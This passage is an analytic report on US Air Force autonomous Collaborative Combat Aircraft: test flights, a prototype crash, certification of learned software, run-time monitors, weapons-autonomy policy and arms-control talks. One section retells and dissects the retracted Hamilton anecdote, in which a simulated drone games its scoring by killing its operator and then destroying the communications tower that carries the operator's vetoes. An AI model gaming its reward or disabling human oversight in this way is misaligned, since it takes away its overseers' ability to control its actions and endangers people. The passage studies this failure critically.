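Other Air Force work is closer to what a CCA has to do. In July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours with software that used machine learning. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* describes a later exercise at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries in an air combat scenario. Project VENOM, also at Eglin, is fitting six F-16s with autonomy software. A pilot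 on board can turn the software on and off, so engineers can try many versions without risking the aircraft each time. The first three F-16s arrived in April 2024, but the Air Force has published much less about VENOM's results than about the X-62A's.

### CCA flights in 2026

In the first announced flight of outside software on a CCA, Collins's Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours in February 2026. General Atomics said the aircraft carried out various commands from an operator on the ground "with high accuracy", but gave no figure. Hivemind's tests on the YFQ-44A followed later that month. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that the software completed every test point needed to show "full integration" with the aircraft. That is a reasonable standard for a first flight, but it does not measure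 the quality of the software's tactics.

Over the summer, both CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters. In a September article on these flights, D'Urso stresses that flying beside a fighter is different from being controlled by it. The CCAs used their own mission autonomy in the same airspace as the fighters, and the fighter pilots did not give them orders. In October, a pilot in an F-22 became the first to give such orders, to a single CCA.

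On 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation, according to Comoglio (2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Stassis (2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*) reports that the aircraft also carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. Of all the 2026 flights, this one comes closest to how the Air Force wants to use CCAs, though carrying out a tactic is easier than winning with it against an opponent trying to defeat it.

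It is hard to tell how much of a CCA's software is learned, because the vendors have not said which functions use machine learning, and they call their products AI, a term that also covers planning algorithms and hand-written rules. As far as is publicly known, takeoff, landing and waypoint flying do not use learning, and older drones did all three without it. The autopilot that keeps the YFQ-42A within limits programmed by engineers is also conventional. Tactics and formation flying are the most likely uses of learned software, given Shield AI's purchase of Heron.

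### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software and resumed flights on 21 May.

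The fault was in a new autopilot for hard, fighter-style maneuvers. General Atomics' president told Trimble that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but the new one had flown only about 43. The new autopilot uses nonlinear inversion, which works backward from the desired motion to the control movements that would produce it. This calculation depends on a model of the aircraft, so if the model has the wrong weight or balance, the control movements will also be wrong.

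Aviation Today (2026) argued that the crash exposed a weakness in the "fail fast" approach to testing, because a program with only a few costly prototypes may have to stop when it loses one. Helfrich answered that the program as a whole never paused. Anduril's aircraft did keep flying, which is a good argument for having two suppliers, but the other design did not fly for six weeks.

The autopilot that failed is part of flight autonomy, the underlying software that engineers rely on to stop mission autonomy from commanding more than the aircraft can handle. The crash is therefore, if anything, a warning about flight autonomy rather than evidence that AI tactics are unsafe.

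### Why learned behavior is hard to certify

To certify ordinary flight software, engineers write down what it must do and trace each requirement to particular lines of code and tests. They cannot do this with a learned program, because its behavior comes from a very large number of numerical settings, and no line of code corresponds to a rule such as "break off the attack if fuel is low". A small change in the sensor data can also lead to a different action.

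Flight tests alone would take a very long time to make up for this. If an aircraft completes *n* flights without a failure, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

- 43 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 7%.
- To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a failure.

A major software update also weakens the evidence from earlier flights. Simulation can supply far more trials than flight testing, and Anduril says its simulators run faster than real time. But a simulator leaves out situations its designers did not think of, and an enemy will try to create such situations.

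Engineers can avoid part of the problem with run-time assurance, in which a small, conventional program monitors the learned one and takes over if the aircraft is about to break a limit. The F-16 has had a similar ground collision system for human pilots since 2014. It predicts the flight path, and if the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than a dozen pilots.

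With a monitor like this, engineers can accept a learned program they do not fully understand, as long as they can certify the monitor and the flight controls it uses. This works well for limits they can state in numbers, such as a minimum altitude or distance from another aircraft. But no simple monitor can check whether a blip on a sensor is an enemy fighter, or whether a tactic is foolish.

### Trust and workload

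A pilot who distrusts a CCA will keep checking on it and lose much of the benefit of having one. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program studied pilots' trust in AI using a small jet trainer at the University of Iowa. A pilot in the front seat followed an AI's commands, which made it seem to a second pilot in the back that the AI was flying. Sensors recorded the second pilot's physical responses as a sign of trust. DARPA has described the method in more detail than the results.

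Pilots can trust automation too much. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitoring automation during a flight simulation task noticed far fewer of its failures when it had been consistently reliable. A CCA that rarely fails could therefore leave its pilot badly prepared for a failure. Anduril developed its planning, monitoring and debriefing tools with former operators. These tools could help if they show pilots where the software is weak as well as why it acted as it did.

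Workload limits how many CCAs one pilot can direct. A common estimate in research on robot control is:

number of robots = (time a robot can work alone ÷ time each order takes) + 1

If a CCA can work alone for 50 seconds and each order takes 10 seconds, one person can handle six CCAs. If a fight cuts the 50 seconds to 20, the number falls to three. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that such estimates fell by up to 67% after including the time drones spent waiting, mostly because the operator had lost track of events. A fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft, so the two Valkyries per pilot at Eglin seem a more realistic guide for now than the larger numbers such estimates can produce. Better evidence will have to come from pilots directing real CCAs, which they began doing only in October 2026.

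### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Col. Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that learned to destroy missile sites in a simulation. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

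News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation.

The reasoning in the story is easy to follow with some made-up numbers. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator refuses three strikes:

- Obeying the operator earns 70 points.
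- Killing the operator and destroying all ten sites earns 100 points, or 50 after a 50-point penalty.
- Destroying the tower and then all ten sites earns 100 points, because nobody thought to set a penalty for it.

The trainers wanted a drone that obeys, but the score rewarded destroying sites. Each penalty rules out only one bad tactic. A milder form of the same problem appeared with real software in AlphaDogfight, where head-on gun attacks won simulated fights but would have broken the safety rules in a training flight.

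But nobody trained the drone in Hamilton's story, so the story is not test evidence and does not show how often, if ever, real software would find such a tactic. If the drone needed approval for every strike, it should also have needed approval to fire at the operator or the tower. It could attack them only if the score encouraged approval but the weapon did not require it. Designers should therefore put that requirement in separate software that the learned program cannot change, and that holds the missile until a human's order arrives.

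## Human judgment over the use of force

Software can hold a missile until a human orders its release, but the Pentagon still has to decide which orders are enough and how much the human must know before giving one. Its rules are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, although many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

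### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The categories in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) depend mainly on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
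- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, choose when to fire and guide the missile, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may also select a specific target group, meaning a discrete group such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft.

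A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack while an operator only supervises. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. A software update or a change in orders could likewise move a CCA from one category to another without changing the aircraft's appearance.

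Weapons in every category must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase, but in a 2018 white paper the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment does not mean manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, then letting the weapon pick targets. A flexible standard may be the only kind that fits both a ship's defensive gun and a CCA, but it is hard to say what would violate it.

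An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

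Some weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, or bases with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

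All but the first of these exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

### Four cases

When a pilot selects one enemy jet on a display and orders a CCA to attack it, the attack is semi-autonomous, even if the software chooses the route and the moment to fire. The July 2026 missile test followed roughly this pattern. The AIM-120 also has some autonomy, because its radar seeker takes over near the target, but that is equally true when a pilot fires one from an F-22. A CCA used this way changes little about the decision to shoot.

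An order to clear an area of hostile aircraft is different, because "hostile aircraft in this area" is a class of targets. A CCA that identifies hostile aircraft and fires on them without further approval is an autonomous weapon system. The exemptions for defense would not cover it, so it would need the senior review. If the pilot approves each target, the CCA is a semi-autonomous system, even on the same mission.

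One case in between is unclear. The pilot might select a flight of four enemy jets, which is a specific target group, only for the jets to scatter among other aircraft. Just Security raises the same problem with a tank formation that breaks up before a drone swarm reaches it. The Pentagon has not explained whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks.

In the third case, the enemy jams the link after the pilot has authorized an attack on one jet. The CCA can continue and still be semi-autonomous, because the pilot has already selected the target. But it may lose track of that jet, which at 540 knots covers 9 nautical miles a minute. After one minute the jet could be anywhere in a circle of about 250 square nautical miles, and after two minutes, about 1,000. If the CCA attacks whatever jet it finds there, it may attack one that nobody selected. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot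 complete an attack as its operator intended must stop or get more input, and without a link it can only stop.

Finally, a CCA might defend a crewed jet from an incoming missile without waiting for an order. This is autonomous because the software selects the target, but it is probably exempt from senior review if an operator can intervene. The exemption includes "networked" defense, so the weapon does not have to be on the jet it protects. It is unclear how much an operator could supervise when the missile is seconds away, or whether the exemption would let the CCA shoot at the fighter that launched the missile, since that aircraft has a person inside. The case is mostly hypothetical for now, because hitting an air-to-air missile with an AIM-120 would be very difficult.

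The Air Force says a human operator decides whether to shoot. If the operator selects or approves each target, CCAs are semi-autonomous and do not need the senior review. But the Air Force's statement describes its policy and does not show what the software could do if that policy changed. Adding an autonomous attack mode would normally trigger the review. The public might not hear about it, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons are reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

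### Rules in motion

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. One may still exist, because the law requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress's defense committees about a change within 30 days but doesn't require a public announcement.

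A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego also warned that an enemy might cause such incidents so that allies would restrict American use of their bases. Such restrictions could be a serious risk for CCAs, which the Air Force wants to scatter among many small airfields.

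CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the update change the definitions to explicitly cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This might change little for the software on board a CCA, because it is already part of an armed aircraft. It would matter more if a program on the ground chose targets for many CCAs at once.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to give "appropriate levels of human judgment" more content. The committee's draft of the annual defense authorization bill, which it finished on 10 June, would put the phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would need:

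- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The draft would also write the senior review into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology rather than banning it. The authorization bill had not become law by early September, and the House and Senate still have to agree on one text. If the provisions become law, the Pentagon would have to work out what a "way to intervene" means for a CCA whose link an enemy has jammed.

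Under the directive, AI in weapons has to follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceable means roughly that the people involved can understand and audit the system, and governable means that they can switch it off if it misbehaves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, found staffing and coordination problems in how the Pentagon puts its responsible-AI guidance into practice. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete. A council that was supposed to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

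NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidance, but four said their projects' requirements did not align with it, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. NPR's account of the projects does not mention CCAs, so these findings are better evidence about oversight across the Pentagon than about this program. Hegseth said in a January speech quoted by NPR that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

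The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also affect who sets doctrine for CCAs, though it is unclear whether CCAs will come under it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service is to set up a component of it.

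### The case for delegating

The argument for letting a CCA choose its own targets rests on three claims:

1. Air combat can move faster than people can approve shots.
2. Enemies will jam the links that carry the approvals.
3. Rivals will let their aircraft decide.

If all three are true, a force that needs a human's approval for every shot may lose to one that does not.

Kendall made this argument himself in 2023, when he told *The New York Times* that whether humans make each decision could be the difference between winning and losing, and that opponents would not accept a requirement that they do. After his X-62A flight in May 2024, he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. But he also said that humans would always oversee the use of weapons, and he has argued that because the law applies to people, the task is to hold people accountable for what AI does.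 He seems to think that a human must set the limits and answer for the result, but need not approve every shot. That is more permissive than the Air Force's stated policy for CCAs.

#### Speed and distinction

Two fighters approaching each other at a combined 1,000 knots would meet about three minutes after detecting each other at 50 nautical miles, though they would fire well before then. A pilot usually has enough time to approve one shot. Approval becomes a bottleneck when one pilot directs several CCAs with several targets each, or when a missile is already on its way. The directive already exempts defense against such missiles, so speed is a better reason to delegate defense than to delegate attack.

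The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human understanding needed to do this, for example when someone's intentions are unclear. The US government replied in a 2018 paper that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Either side could be right depending on the target, since a radar station is much easier to recognize than a combatant in civilian clothes.

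In 2003, crews operating the Patriot air defense system in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had little time to check, did not catch the mistake before approving the launch. An operator who sees only the machine's classification may add very little judgment.

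#### Jammed links and accountability

CSIS calls dependence on a link to an operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. This is a good argument for letting a CCA finish an attack that a human has ordered, but a weaker one for letting it choose new targets, because a CCA that loses its link can instead hold fire and fly home. If it were required to do so, the Air Force would lose the use of the aircraft's missiles when it needed them, and an enemy who knew this would have a strong reason to jam the link.

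It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for an attack that nobody could stop. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon is autonomous enough, neither its programmers nor its commander can fairly be blamed for what it does, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch added in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that criminal liability usually depends on intent, and that American law protects the military and its contractors from most civil claims.

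Kendall would presumably say that the commander who sent the aircraft is responsible, as with any other weapon. This works fairly well if the commander could foresee what the aircraft would do, but less well for learned software whose behavior its engineers cannot trace to particular rules. Keeping records of target selection, as the Senate committee wants, would help investigators find out what happened, but would not by itself settle who was to blame.

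#### Rivals and dignity

The evidence that rivals will delegate is mixed. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, a drone that crashes into its target, as autonomous. A CSIS paper uses the V2U to argue that the United States is falling behind, but it states at one point that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is already doing so. Even if the V2U is fully autonomous, it attacks ground targets, so its use is only indirect evidence of what China would allow a combat jet to do.

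Some critics think that what rivals do is irrelevant. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans. On this view, killing a person because of a calculation that no human considered offends that person's dignity, even if the calculation is accurate. One reply is that a pilot who fires at a symbol from 40 miles away also gives little thought to the victim. Defenders of the objection can answer that the pilot still decided to kill and could have declined. Better sensors would not settle this disagreement. The objection does not apply when the enemy aircraft is also uncrewed, which will become more common as other countries build their own versions of the CCA.

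### Air-to-air combat and ground strike

Most of these objections are weaker in the air. Few civilians fly through a battle, and an enemy fighter is a military target wherever it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Its suggested restrictions include limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area and duration of an attack, avoiding places with civilians and keeping human supervision. A CCA that could attack only enemy fighters, over a closed area of ocean and for ten minutes, could meet most of these conditions. Unpredictable software would still be a problem, as would a jammed link, which could prevent human supervision.

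The main danger is mistaken identity. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298. People fired in both cases, so human control does not always prevent such mistakes. The cases also show that airliners fly near wars. A conflict over Taiwan would begin close to some of the busiest air routes in Asia, with many friendly aircraft also in the sky.

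The argument doesn't apply to the strike missions the Air Force also has in mind for CCAs. Trucks, buildings and people on the ground can switch between civilian and military roles, and a sensor may not show the difference. If the Air Force ever approved autonomous air-to-air attacks, that approval should not automatically cover ground targets. The directive already requires a new review for a substantially different set of targets.

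### Escalation and arms races

Uncrewed aircraft could make wars more likely, because leaders risk fewer lives by sending them. They could also make a crisis easier to contain, because no crew member dies when one is lost. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested both ideas in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), using war games with national security professionals. Participants were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but they responded with more restraint when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. In a real case that fits this pattern, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone in 2019. He said the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

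Lin-Greenberg's games concerned remotely piloted aircraft, so they are reasonable evidence about the loss of a CCA but little evidence about a CCA firing without a human's approval. In a more relevant RAND war game, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was one game with imagined technology, but the mechanism is plausible. If two sides' aircraft both respond to threats within seconds, a mistake could lead to an exchange of missiles before either government knows about it. Requiring human approval for each shot would slow such an exchange.

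The claim that CCAs will start an arms race is harder to test. Several countries were already building similar aircraft, in large part because of their low cost and the numbers that could be fielded. Delegating the decision to fire could add a separate race, because an outsider cannot see whether a CCA needs human approval. Each side might assume that the other had removed this requirement, and remove its own. This also makes a treaty difficult to verify, since inspectors can count aircraft but would need access to secret software to check whether they require approval.

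### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support one. In 2023 it issued a legally nonbinding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024.

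The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. At a conference in Geneva that November, most states wanted to begin negotiating one, but Russia and the United States opposed this. Because the convention works by consensus, a few opponents can block a treaty, and the conference adopted a weaker mandate. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines did, but a treaty without the United States, Russia or China would not bind the air forces most likely to use aircraft like the CCA against each other.
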